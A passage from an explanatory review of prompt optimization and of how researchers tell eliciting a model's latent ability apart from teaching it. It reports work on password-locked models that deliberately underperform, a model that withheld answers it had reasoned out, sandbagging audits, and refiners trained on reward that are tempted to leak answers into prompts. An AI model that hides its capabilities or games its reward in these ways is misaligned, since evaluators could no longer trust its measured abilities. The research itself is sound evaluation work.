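With a higher token limit, Haiku broke the citation rule slightly less often under the refined prompts than under the seed prompt, and MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimizer to the strongest. Under the 200-token limit, MIPROv2's prompts had lost nearly half of their answers on the test. The search had still chosen them, presumably because so many of the remaining answers were right.

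The longer limit didn't fix the format. The key phrases of the requirements survived in 61 of 63 checks, yet Haiku often wrote its reasoning first. A text search for key phrases doesn't detect whether another line in the prompt contradicts them. Haiku had also broken the JSON rule under the seed prompt, in 90% of its HotpotQA responses, but mostly by putting code formatting marks around the object, which a program can easily strip out. A paragraph of reasoning is harder to handle. If the housing office's software accepted only a label, it would fail on every response that included reasoning. The exact-match score would not reveal the problem, because Han and Kim's scoring program looked for the first JSON object anywhere in the text.

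#### How much of the gain came from reasoning?

The seed prompt demanded only JSON, which kept Haiku from working through multi-step questions. The refined prompts let it do so, and this is probably part of why they helped. But Han and Kim didn't test reasoning in isolation, for instance by adding only a request for reasoning to the seed prompt, and their figures suggest that something else helped as well.

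In a second set of runs, any response that broke a requirement scored zero. TextGrad's prompts from those runs reached an exact match of 0.428 under the longer limit, which is about 70 more right answers on the 300 answerable questions than the seed prompt got. Only 13.1% of the 450 responses, about 59, had reasoning before the JSON object. Even if that reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one in all 59, about 11 of the extra right answers must have come from some other change.

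Shorter answers are a likely reason for Han and Kim's gains, as in FAPO's HotpotQA pipeline, where a request for short answers produced most of the improvement. Han and Kim's seed prompt allowed 20 words, while exact match usually requires a bare name or date. The SQuAD 2.0 results also fit this explanation, since exact match rose from 0.350 to between 0.720 and 0.780 on questions about a single passage, which seldom need much reasoning. If this is right, a good part of the gain came from a rule about the form of the answer that the seed prompt left unstated. The paper doesn't print the refined prompts, so readers can't check this.

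There is also evidence that reasoning before the answer helps. Under the stricter scoring, GEPA's prompts led to less of this reasoning, and their exact match with the longer limit was 0.549 instead of 0.622. But the stricter scoring changed other things as well, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

The third task, IFEval, tests whether a model follows explicit instructions that a program can check. With a one-sentence seed prompt telling it to follow every instruction, Haiku scored 0.908. The optimizers changed the average by between −0.9 and +0.1 points. The score had little room to rise, and each item already included its own rules, so a refiner had little to add.

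These findings come from one target model and a small search, in which each run tried between one and ten prompts. Han and Kim say they analysed the cut-off responses after seeing the results. The cut-off is still hard to dispute, because every unreadable response stopped at exactly the limit.

### Which edits help which tasks?

Gong and Wen tried to answer this question statistically in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, published in May 2026. They collected nearly 20,000 pairs of consecutive prompts from optimizer runs on five models and eleven benchmarks, and recorded how accuracy changed from one prompt to the next. Their main analysis uses only the 2,095 pairs from MIPROv2. They used the other 17,708, from TextGrad and GEPA, as a rough check on the direction of the results.

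GPT-4o rated each prompt from 1 to 10 on twelve features, such as clarity, politeness and the amount of redundant information. For each of five groups of tasks, Gong and Wen then tested whether accuracy tended to rise when a feature's rating rose. They adjusted for the state of the prompt before the edit, including its length and the room left for improvement.

Twelve features tested in five groups make 60 tests, and about three would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Eleven were significant, but only two remained so after correction for the number of tests, both on what the researchers call sequential tasks. Edits that added redundant information were associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and edits that asked the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points.

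Even these two results are shaky. One part of the paper lists two datasets as sequential tasks, while another lists only one, a puzzle about the last letters of words. The researchers also repeated the analysis with simple text measures instead of GPT-4o's ratings, using word count as a stand-in for redundant information. On sequential tasks, longer prompts were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, the opposite of the result this check was supposed to confirm.

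In a separate set of 15 tests on the phrases that optimizers inserted, two more associations remained significant after correction. Phrases like "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points on maths, and requests to be brief or simple with a loss of 8.3 points on logic puzzles. A request for brevity could plausibly cut reasoning short. The maths result is less convincing because most of it comes from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted loss was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other maths dataset. The models also started at 97% on maths, so an edit could lower the score far more than raise it. Gong and Wen found only a weak link between room for improvement and gains across all the tasks, but that doesn't rule out a ceiling effect in maths.

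The paper claims more broadly that complicated prompts hurt performance on maths and multi-step questions, while step-by-step instructions help with logic. The researchers label most of the evidence for these claims exploratory, and developers shouldn't choose edits based on it. Cause and effect can also be reversed, since an optimizer may add warnings because a prompt is already failing.

It is also hard to tell which edit helped, because optimizers make several at once. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) describes an optimizer that, working on prompts with five sections, changed an average of 4.3 sections in its first round and 1.3 in later rounds. If the score rises after the first rewrite, any of the changed sections could be responsible. Testing the parts of a prompt separately, as Melcer and colleagues did on the truth-telling puzzles, gives a much better idea of which one matters.

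### Prompts that work without making sense

The best-known odd prompt comes from the same 2024 study by Battle and Gollapudi. They had each model tune its own prompt for the maths problems, using an optimizer from the DSPy library. In one run, Llama2-70B's winning system message was an instruction to "plot a course through this turbulence" and locate an anomaly, and the answer had to start with "Captain's Log, Stardate". Battle told Communications of the ACM that he would never have written it himself, but that "it worked the best".

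It is doubtful that the *Star Trek* prompt worked at all. With it, Llama2-70B scored 66% on the 50 problems that the optimizer used. On 50 others, the model scored 52% with the prompt and 60% with no system message. That difference is only four problems, so the prompt may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped on new problems.

Battle and Gollapudi judged the *Star Trek* prompt more favourably by comparing it with the best of their own 60 system messages, which combined phrases such as "This will be fun!" and "You are an expert mathematician." Averaged over both sets of problems, the *Star Trek* prompt scored 59% and the best hand-written message 56%. But the optimizer had chosen its prompt on one set and the researchers had chosen theirs on the other, so each average includes one score inflated by selection. None of the 60 messages made much difference to Llama2-70B.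 When asked to reason step by step, it scored between 62% and 70% on 100 problems, depending on the message, while the request for reasoning had itself added 45 points.

Cho and colleagues print prompts that make even less sense and still score well. For subtracting one number from another, the refined prompt contains instructions to subtract and then take away another 8. It also includes a worked example, with a note that the expected answer doesn't fit and a conclusion that it is correct anyway. Gemma 7B scored 100% with this prompt. For putting words in alphabetical order, a prompt with instructions to swap the first two words scored 91.5%.

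The subtraction prompt does contain a useful example, in which 84 and 16 give 68. Gemma seems to have followed the example and ignored the instruction. Small models may often do this. For the sentence-similarity task, GEPA produced a prompt that tells the model to merge the two sentences into one. A model that obeyed would get nothing right, but Gemma scored 18.8%, just below the 20.0% it scored with the hand-written prompt. Reading a refined prompt is therefore not enough to explain a gain, because the target model may be responding to only a small part of it.

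Some irrelevant text may really improve a model's answers. That would be good evidence that the model already had the ability, since a message about starships can't teach arithmetic, but it would be a poor basis for a product. A developer has some reason to expect a prompt that states a rule of the task to help with new items, and perhaps with other models, but no such reason to expect this of a prompt about a starship captain. Battle and Gollapudi found no phrase that reliably helped all three of their models. Text that looks equally harmless can also hurt performance, as the trivia about honey and the Nile did for GPT-5 Mini. The simplest precaution is to delete the irrelevant passage and run both versions on new items.

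## What does a gain show about abilities that default prompting misses?

When a refined prompt raises the score on held-out items, the target model's weights are the same as before. It is natural to conclude that the model had the ability all along and that the default prompt failed to bring it out. The conclusion is often right, but it depends on four assumptions:

- The same model produced both scores.
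- The difference isn't luck.
- The higher score comes from better work on the task, not from a change in how the scoring program reads the answers.
- The refined prompt didn't supply the ability.

### Checking the assumptions

A developer who runs an open model on their own machine knows that the weights haven't changed. A customer of a commercial service has to trust the provider on this, and Yang and Li's scores suggest that the service can change within days. Alternating between the old and new prompts on the same day guards against most such changes.

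A significance test deals with luck in the average, but an average doesn't show what happened to each item. In the housing example, the refined prompt raised the number of correct labels from 124 to 142 out of 200. It may have fixed 18 emails and broken none, or fixed 40 and broken 22. The model's answers may also vary, so that under the default prompt it labels some emails correctly in one run out of three. A refined prompt that gets those emails right every time makes the model more reliable, but the default prompt had already shown the ability. Repeated runs help to tell which of these happened. If the model labels an email correctly a third of the time, the chance of at least one correct label in ten runs is

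$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10} \approx 0.98$$

If ten default runs all fail on an email and ten runs with the refined prompt all succeed, the model almost certainly has an ability that the default prompt did not elicit.

A model's score can rise even when its work hasn't improved. GPT-5 Mini was no worse at mathematics with trivia in its prompt, but it scored lower because most of its answers were missing. Deleting the trivia would raise the score without improving the mathematics.

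The hardest assumption to check is that the prompt didn't supply the ability. Even when the weights are fixed, a prompt can teach the model something, because the model can use whatever it reads. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by distinguishing between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

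The distinction is useful, though it has no sharp boundary. A prompt with twenty difficult words and their translations would fall between the two. Of the changes refiners make, removing a handicap or asking for a way of working fits the definition best, and supplying facts fits it worst. A stronger refiner can also help by doing part of the task itself.

### Why failed prompts prove less than successful ones

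Write $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of reasonable prompts, $S(p)$ for the model's true score under prompt $p$, and $t$ for the score that counts as having the ability. Then Greenblatt and colleagues' definition becomes

$$\text{the model has the ability} \iff S(p) \ge t \text{ for at least one } p \in \mathcal{R}$$

One prompt that works is enough to show that a model has an ability, but showing that the model lacks it would require failure under every reasonable prompt, and there are far too many to try. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if some prompt elicits it but that person doesn't know the prompt.

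Failures still count for something. Imagine that a refiner writes $k$ drafts independently and that a share $f$ of all the drafts it could write would work. The chance that every draft fails is

$$(1-f)^k$$

If each draft has a 1% chance of working, there is a 37% chance that 100 drafts all fail and about a 5% chance that 300 all fail. So 300 failures are decent evidence that fewer than 1% of this refiner's drafts would work, provided the tests are accurate enough to identify a good draft. They are much weaker evidence about prompts this refiner wouldn't write, such as prompts with worked examples if it writes only instructions.

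The asymmetry also depends on the four assumptions. A lucky score or a leaked answer can make a model seem to have an ability it lacks, so a single success proves the ability only after evaluators have ruled out both.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Nobody knows in advance which abilities a search should find in an ordinary model. To create a known ability to search for, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models that were good at a task to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They could then try to restore the full performance without the password and compare the result with what they knew the model could do.

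The main experiments tested models with about 7 billion parameters, now long superseded, on writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions. A password contains no information about programming, so if adding it to the prompt sharply improves coding performance, the ability must already be in the model. Someone who tested the model with only the default prompt would conclude that it codes about as well as a model with 1 billion parameters.

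The researchers tested fine-tuning (further training that changes the weights) rather than prompt searches. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. The exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on others. In a model with both coding and mathematics locked, demonstrations from one subject could also unlock the other.

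Bad demonstrations recovered less of the locked models' ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an early open model, they became more accurate than Llama 7B but less accurate than they were with the password. Their improvement over Llama 7B is good evidence of elicitation, because the demonstrations can't have taught the models to give better answers than the ones they contained. The remaining gap means that fine-tuning can also understate an ability that a model certainly has.

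The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, using only a signal for whether each answer was correct. It recovered most of the performance on code and code explanations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward. A prompt search has a similar problem when every draft scores zero, because the refiner can't use the scores to choose between drafts.

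Greenblatt and colleagues consider these models a poor fit for judging prompt-based methods, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist prompting. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) note that prompting brings out abilities of this kind fairly easily. But they also trained a model that often worked out the right answer in its private reasoning and left it out of its replies under every kind of prompting they tried.

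How often a method succeeds on planted abilities may depend mostly on how the researchers planted them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models trained from scratch with a password needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had the lock added afterwards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform for other reasons. The experiments show that a model can have an ability that its default behaviour doesn't reveal, but they don't measure how often refined prompts find such abilities in ordinary models.

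### Measuring how much help a model needed

Another way to separate elicitation from teaching is to measure how much information the model needed before it could do the task. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) developed such a measure for fine-tuning in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They point out that a model can fail at first and improve with training whether the ability was latent or absent, but the amount it has to learn should differ.

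Their measure uses surprise. If a model gives the correct label a probability of one half, seeing that label costs one bit. If it gives the label a probability of one quarter, the cost is two bits. During training, the researchers record the cost of each example just before the model learns from it, and subtract the average cost of new examples once training is over. The total is the excess description length, or EDL:

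$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\big]$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the cost of example $i$ on first sight and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the trained model's average cost on new examples.

Suppose two models both guess at random on four-choice questions, for a loss of 2 bits per question, and training on 1,000 examples brings both down to 0.2 bits. The first model reaches 0.2 after learning from one example, so its EDL is 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, and its loss averages 0.9 bits above the final 0.2, so its EDL is about 900 bits. The models have the same scores before and after training, but the first probably only needed to learn what the task was, while the second had to learn the material.

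Donoway and colleagues use the question "What is 2 + 2?" to illustrate how one example can be enough. Reasonable replies include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". A model may be able to give all three, but the question doesn't specify which one the user wants. A single example would make that clear, and a sentence in a refined prompt can too.

*Bits That Count* applies the measure to real models on arithmetic, reading, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that one example is sometimes enough. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

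*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* measures help by counting how many parameters (individual weights) training has to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a model with no fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. If each parameter takes 16 bits to store, a hundred of them hold 200 bytes, about as much as two short sentences of plain text, which leaves very little room for a new skill.

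However, some of the recovered half may come from better formatting, because a model with no fine-tuning often doesn't answer in the expected form. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn format quickly and that this can look like the start of real learning, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

#### Prompts made of numbers

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could add an ability as well as reveal one. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes a measure that leaves them alone. A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt skips the words and inserts such lists directly, after a training procedure has adjusted the numbers to improve the model's output as much as possible. Nordby defines the distance between a model $M$ and a behaviour as the smallest number of these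 soft tokens that gets the error low enough:

$$C(M, D, T) = \min\{\, n : L(M, D, n) \le T \,\}$$

A behaviour is more accessible if the model needs fewer soft tokens to bring its error on the task data down to an acceptable level. If one token is enough, the behaviour is easily accessible. If it takes many, the behaviour is distant, and if no number is enough, the model's input may offer no way to produce it.

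These are some of Nordby's results for the smallest model tested, which has 70 million parameters. Lower numbers are better.

| Soft tokens | Error, repeating one token | Error, repeating nine tokens | Error, predicting ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1 | 13.3 | 3.41 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 6.42 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 2.37 | 3.42 |
| 16 | 0.0002 | 1.16 | 3.42 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.005 | 3.41 |

With the acceptable error set at 2, repeating one token forever is at a distance of one. Repeating a string of nine tokens is at a distance between five and sixteen, because Nordby tested no lengths in between. Soft prompts didn't help at all with ordinary text. The model's original training had already optimised it for that task, so there was probably nothing left to elicit.

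The distance is only as reliable as the training procedure that finds the numbers, so a failure still doesn't prove that an ability is absent. A soft token can also hold far more information than a word, and that information comes from many training examples. A success with soft prompts therefore doesn't mean that a refiner could get the same result in plain English.

#### Where teaching begins

Measuring how much information a prompt adds can't settle every case, because some new information is very short. The housing office's policy that "a broken lift is an emergency" takes six words to state, and the model had no other source for it. Singh's phone assistant needed only the rule that every transport request should go to the taxi tool. Both would look like elicitation if judged by the number of bits added.

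What a gain shows depends partly on how one describes the ability. The refined prompt elicited the phone assistant's existing ability to call a tool when given a clear rule, but it also taught the assistant the developer's preference for taxis, which it didn't know. A claim about a latent ability should therefore describe the ability narrowly enough to exclude whatever the prompt supplied. It is fair to conclude from the housing gain that the model can sort emails by a stated policy, but not that it knew which repairs were urgent.

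### Do short answers change which model is better?

In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) argues that default prompts hide some of what large models can do. He tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks, and small models did better than large ones on 115 of the problems (7.7%). He thinks the large models made mistakes because they wrote too much.

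To test this, he ran three small and four large models, all from 2024 or earlier, on those 115 problems again. One prompt set no length limit, and another asked for a brief answer, such as a solution in under 50 words.

| Prompt | Small models (%) | Large models (%) | Small models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 |
| Brief answer | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 |

With a word limit, the large models gained 26 points, while the small ones lost about 3. A third prompt asked for only the answer, and the large models scored 61.7%, so a little reasoning seems to have been better than none. A word limit can't teach a model science or arithmetic, so if the gain is real, the large models could already solve many of these problems.

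The evidence for the reversal in the title is much weaker. Small models still led overall, and large models overtook them on only two of the five benchmarks. On grade-school maths, the large models finished 7.7 points ahead, but the test had only 13 problems, so they led by one problem. On science questions, they led by less than two problems out of 11. On reading comprehension, the small models' lead grew slightly.

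The choice of problems also made a gain more likely. Hakim picked these 115 because the large models had done badly on them, and he used a setting that makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt every time. Almost any change of wording might have turned some of those failures into successes. A better test would include an equally new prompt without a word limit and run the brief prompt on the other 1,370 problems, where it might lower the large models' scores.

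On the multiple-choice problems, which make up 68 of the 115, the brief prompt also asks for a letter. The unlimited prompt has only the question and the word "Answer". The scoring program marks a response wrong if it can't find a clear choice, so a large model that explained the right answer without naming its letter could have lost the point. Some of the 26-point gain may therefore come from the request for a letter rather than from brevity.

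### Reading an ability from inside the model

Other researchers look for latent abilities without relying on what the model writes. They train a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers inside the model while it processes a text. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) used probes to study whether models recognise what a user's request would require. Recognising this isn't the same as being able to carry out the request.

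The researchers labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or comparison, and whether it changes something in the world. Asking for the chemical element with the symbol Fe involves none of these, while asking an assistant to find this month's bills and pay the largest involves all three. Using Llama 3.1 8B's internal state just before it began to answer, the probes got all three labels right for 94% of 920 test requests. When the researchers gave the model definitions and four labelled examples and asked it to state the labels itself, it got all three right for only 68%. In three other small models, the gap between the probes' accuracy and that of the model's stated labels was 25 to 38 points.

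The models may have information they fail to express. But a probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the task instead of finding the answer inside the model. These probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the model was given four. Choo and colleagues also trained classifiers that never used a language model's internal state, including one based on patterns of words and letters. These help to show how much the training contributed.

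| Method | Labelled examples | All three labels right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B states the labels | 4 | 68.0 |
| Classifier using word and letter patterns | 1,600 | 86.0 |
| Probes on Llama 3.1 8B's internal state | 1,600 | 94.0 |

The text classifier beat Llama's own answers by 18 points without access to Llama. So most of the 26-point gap could come from the extra examples, and only the remaining 8 points clearly depend on Llama's internal state.

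A harder test provides stronger evidence for the probes. The researchers wrote 220 requests with misleading wording, such as one that mentions a report called "Current Stock" but also supplies the number the user is asking for. The probes got all three labels right for 60% of these, against 39% for the best text classifier, so the internal state evidently contains more than surface wording. However, the paper doesn't report how often the models stated the right labels for these requests, so the probes' accuracy can't be compared with that of the models' own statements.

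The labels also follow conventions that four examples may not fully convey. "Find a hotel", for instance, counts as changing nothing even if the user plainly intends to book. Llama scored 98% on that label, close to the probe's 99%. It did worst on whether a request needs outside information, scoring 79% against the probe's 97%. That boundary is less obvious, because the researchers count a fact as available if the model already knows it.

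Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training might get the models to state the labels correctly, and that they didn't test whether the models use this information when choosing a tool. A refined prompt would make a fairer comparison with the probes than four fixed examples, because a refiner could read the 1,600 labelled requests and write down the conventions that the probes learned from them. If Llama then stated the labels correctly 94% of the time, its original score of 68% would mostly have measured how well the four examples conveyed the task.

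## Whose ability is measured when a stronger model writes the prompt?

A refiner that does the task better than the target model can put some of its own ability into the prompt. Suppose a tenant emails the housing office about a smell of rotten eggs in the kitchen and doesn't mention gas. A strong refiner might add knowledge to the prompt, such as the fact that this smell often means a gas leak. It might add a method, such as checking for danger to people first. If the refiner has read the email, it might write that the email is an EMERGENCY, and the target model then only has to copy that word.

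Any of these prompts could produce the right label, and the score would then reflect both models' abilities, even though it is credited to the target model. This may not matter to a company that always runs the two together, but someone who wants to know what the target model can do has to separate the two contributions. How hard that is depends mostly on whether the refiner has read the question that the target is about to answer.

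### How much can a prompt hold?

Take a test of 200 questions with four options each. Picking out one of four equally likely options takes two bits, so the whole answer key takes

$$200 \times \log_2 4 = 400 \text{ bits}$$

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token prompt can hold at most

$$500 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 8{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

Readable English carries much less information because most words are partly predictable, but 500 tokens of it probably still carry about 2,000 bits. In practice, the prompt also needs a cue to match each answer to its question. If a cue word and an answer letter take three tokens together, 500 tokens would cover about 165 of the 200 questions. A refiner with access to the labelled questions could therefore write a prompt that lets the target answer most of them correctly without making it any better at the subject.

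A fixed prompt is finished before the target reads the test questions. If the refiner has never seen a particular question, it can't put the answer in the prompt, except by luck. Held-out items are therefore a good defence against memorised answers, unless they nearly duplicate the tuning items or the refiner saw them during training. The prompt can still contain a useful rule, a fact that several questions share, or a habit of the test's writers, such as making C the right answer more often.

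*p1* shows that memorised material helps little on new problems. When its refiner trained on a single item from the instruction-following set, Qwen3-4B's success rate on that item rose by 38 points, but its test score only went from 35.0% to 35.4%. GEPA's prompt for the AIME problems included a condition, apparently taken from a training problem, for when a point lies on a segment of fixed length between the two axes. Qwen3-4B scored 46.9% on the next year's problems with this prompt and 47.0% without it.

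Per-input rewriting removes the protection that held-out items give, because the refiner reads each test question before the target does. On a four-option question, the refiner can pass on the answer in two bits, or a single letter. A hint that rules out two of the options takes one bit and raises a guessing model's expected accuracy from 25% to 50%.

### Looking for leaked answers

The simplest check is to search the prompt for the answer. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) does this for reasoning that one model hands to another. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a program looks for the correct number standing alone in the text. Answers to multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles can take many forms, so a judge model finds the earliest point where the text gives the complete answer. For the puzzles, another judge records which parts of the solution have appeared so far, because a text can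 reveal most of a puzzle's grid without completing it.

A text search misses hints that don't contain the answer. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, use a check that can catch some of these. They trained Qwen3-4B to rewrite each reasoning problem for another model, and rewarded it when that model answered correctly. A refiner trained this way has a strong incentive to solve the problem and write the answer into the question. They therefore subtract a penalty if the rewrite makes the correct answer much easier to predict:

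$$\frac{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x)}{\text{PPL}(y^* \mid x')} > \tau$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $x'$ the rewrite, $y^*$ the correct answer and $\tau$ the tolerance. PPL is perplexity, which is higher when a judge model gives the answer a lower probability. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by that probability. If the judge gives the answer a probability of 1/8 after the original question and 1/2 after the rewrite, perplexity falls from 8 to 2 and the ratio is 4. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the number of bits per answer token that the rewrite added. Here it is 2 bits, enough to identify one of four equally likely options.

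Suppose a problem asks for the total takings from 15 cups at \$2 and 20 cups at \$2, and the refiner turns it into "add 30 and 40". A text search for 70 would find nothing, but a judge model would find 70 much easier to predict. On a long problem, a refiner might do one of many steps and stay under the tolerance. Some rewrites that don't do any of the solving will also make the answer more predictable just by being clearer, so setting the tolerance is a matter of judgement.

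Some leaks are part of the method's design. In *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Bootstrapping LLMs on Downstream Tasks*, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite sentences before it classifies their sentiment. They instruct it to strengthen the positive feeling in positive sentences and the negative feeling in negative ones. Choosing the instruction based on the correct label gives away the answer, while choosing it based on the model's own guess just makes that guess more emphatic.

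### Separating the two contributions

Five checks help to work out where a gain came from.

| Check | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| The target refines its own prompt | How much of the gain needs no other model |
| The refiner does the task alone | Whether copied answers could explain the pair's score |
| A weaker model refines the prompt | Whether the refiner has to be good at the task |
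| Scoring uses held-out items | Whether a fixed prompt works beyond the items used to tune it |
| A leakage check on the prompts | Whether the refiner passed on answers or parts of them |

Consider an invented example with 200 held-out questions, each with four options.

| Set-up | Right answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Target with the seed prompt | 80 | 40% |
| Target with a prompt it refined itself | 124 | 62% |
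| Target with a prompt from a stronger model | 140 | 70% |
| Stronger model alone | 180 | 90% |

The stronger model took no part in the step from 40% to 62%, so its knowledge can't explain the gain. This is decent evidence that the seed prompt understated the target's ability. It doesn't show what was wrong with the seed prompt, which may only have led the target to write its answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. The feedback during refinement may also have supplied facts, as the chip manuals did for GPT-4o. The target might score above 62% with a prompt from a better writer. Several gains in earlier sections are of this kind, including those in the GEPA paper and in Chen's audit, where one model was both writer and target.

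The rise from 62% to 70% is a net gain of 16 correct answers. Luck is a plausible explanation if the stronger model's prompt corrected 48 wrong answers and made 32 right answers wrong, but an unlikely one if those numbers were 23 and 7.

If the step is real, the stronger model wrote a better prompt than the target did. It may have supplied knowledge that the target lacked, or found wording that better drew out an ability the target already had. In the second case, the extra 8 points also reflect the target's ability, which self-refinement had not fully drawn out. Testing a weaker refiner can help to distinguish the two cases. If a model that scores 35% alone writes a prompt that also takes the target to 70%, the gain probably doesn't depend on superior knowledge of the subject.

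With per-input rewriting, there is a less flattering explanation. Suppose that the stronger model leaks its answer on a share $\lambda$ of the questions, that the target always copies it, and that the target scores 62% on the rest. If the leaked questions are no easier or harder than the others, the leaks needed to reach 70% are

$$0.90\lambda + 0.62(1-\lambda) = 0.70 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx 0.29$$

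So leaks on 29% of the questions would account for the whole 8-point step. If the target scored only 40% on the rest, leaks on 60% of the questions would account for the entire rise from the seed prompt. The stronger model's own score limits what the target could score by copying alone. Had the stronger model scored 55%, copying all its answers would have given the target 55%, and the target would have had to contribute something itself to reach 70%.

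In the chess benchmark, Gemini was better at the puzzles than any target model, but the fixed prompts it wrote under GEPA helped only slightly. Little of what Gemini does to find a good move seems to have fitted into general instructions. These checks can only narrow down the explanations, because nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability in advance, whereas researchers do know it for password-locked models.

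#### When the small model gives the answer

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) report some of these comparisons in *Prompt-R1*. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model to question a larger one over several turns. The small model writes the prompts, reads the replies and gives the final answer itself. These are some of the results with GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, scored by exact match.

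| Test | Trained small model alone (%) | GPT-4o-mini alone (%) | Both, small model untrained (%) | Both, small model trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 95.31 | 83.59 | 84.38 | 97.66 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 8.59 | 25.78 | 3.91 | 28.13 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-step questions) | 41.41 | 33.59 | 1.56 | 48.44 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 39.84 | 63.28 | 49.22 | 70.31 |

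The trained small model scored 95.31% on the maths test without any help, so it could account for most of the 14-point gain over GPT-4o-mini that the paper reports. GPT-4o-mini added only 2.3 points to the small model's score. All the scores are consistent with a test of 128 questions, in which case 2.3 points would be three questions.

On PopQA, the small model alone got fewer than one question in ten right, so nearly all the knowledge must have come from GPT-4o-mini. The pair beat GPT-4o-mini by about three questions, but GPT-4o-mini alone matched the pair when asked to reason step by step. The last two tests are the best evidence for cooperation, because the pair beat its better member by 7 points on each.

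*How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) separates the roles more clearly. A small trained model writes advice for each input, and the larger model answers. This makes the larger model's contribution easier to see, although the adviser still reads every question and could include an answer in its advice.

### How good does the refiner have to be?

A poor refiner can greatly lower the answering model's score. Putting the untrained small model between the user and GPT-4o-mini cut the score on 2WikiMultihopQA from 33.59% to 1.56%. Scores fell on all six of the paper's question-answering tests and rose slightly on the three maths tests.

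*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) reports similar damage when models revise answers instead of prompts. One model drafts an answer, another criticises it and a third, the refiner, revises it. In the set-up with Qwen3-32B, 12 of 30 combinations of benchmark and refiner size ended with a lower score than the first draft. The paper examines 50 cases in which a refiner with 0.6 billion parameters made an answer worse. The refiner mostly changed parts that were already right, and in nine cases it followed misleading criticism that a 32-billion-parameter refiner ignored. A refiner that rewrites questions could do similar harm by dropping a condition that the target model needs.

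Giving a small model the correct answer doesn't make it a good refiner either. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave small models the correct answers to problems they had got wrong and asked them to write hints for themselves. When the models tried again with the hints, accuracy improved by only 4.4%. The hints that worked differed little in meaning from those that didn't.

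In the translation part of their study, Zhou, Xiang and colleagues compared rewriters of different sizes. The rewriter rephrases a German text, which Alpaca, an early open model, then translates into English. The table gives BLEU scores for four subject areas.

| Rewriter | Computing | Medicine | Law | Koran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.75 | 31.67 | 24.21 | 12.37 |
| 60 million parameters | 26.23 | 29.36 | 23.32 | 11.20 |
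| 220 million parameters | 26.90 | 32.25 | 26.83 | 11.90 |
| 406 million parameters | 28.06 | 34.57 | 26.94 | 12.51 |

In every subject, the smallest rewriter lowered the score and the largest raised it, by between 0.1 and 2.9 points. The rewriters differ in more than size, since the middle one is a different kind of model from the other two. The gains are also hard to attribute to Alpaca. The researchers had a language model translate the English reference translations back into German, then trained the rewriter to turn the original German into that version. The rewriter could therefore learn how professional translators handle medical or legal phrases and put some of that knowledge into the text Alpaca reads.

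#### A small refiner against frontier models

Among competent refiners, being better at the task doesn't guarantee better prompts. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to read ten graded attempts by a target model, gpt-oss-20b, and write one fixed prompt for the whole task. The refiner's reward was the target's accuracy under each prompt. The table gives the target's test scores, and the first two rows are calculated from the gains reported in the paper.

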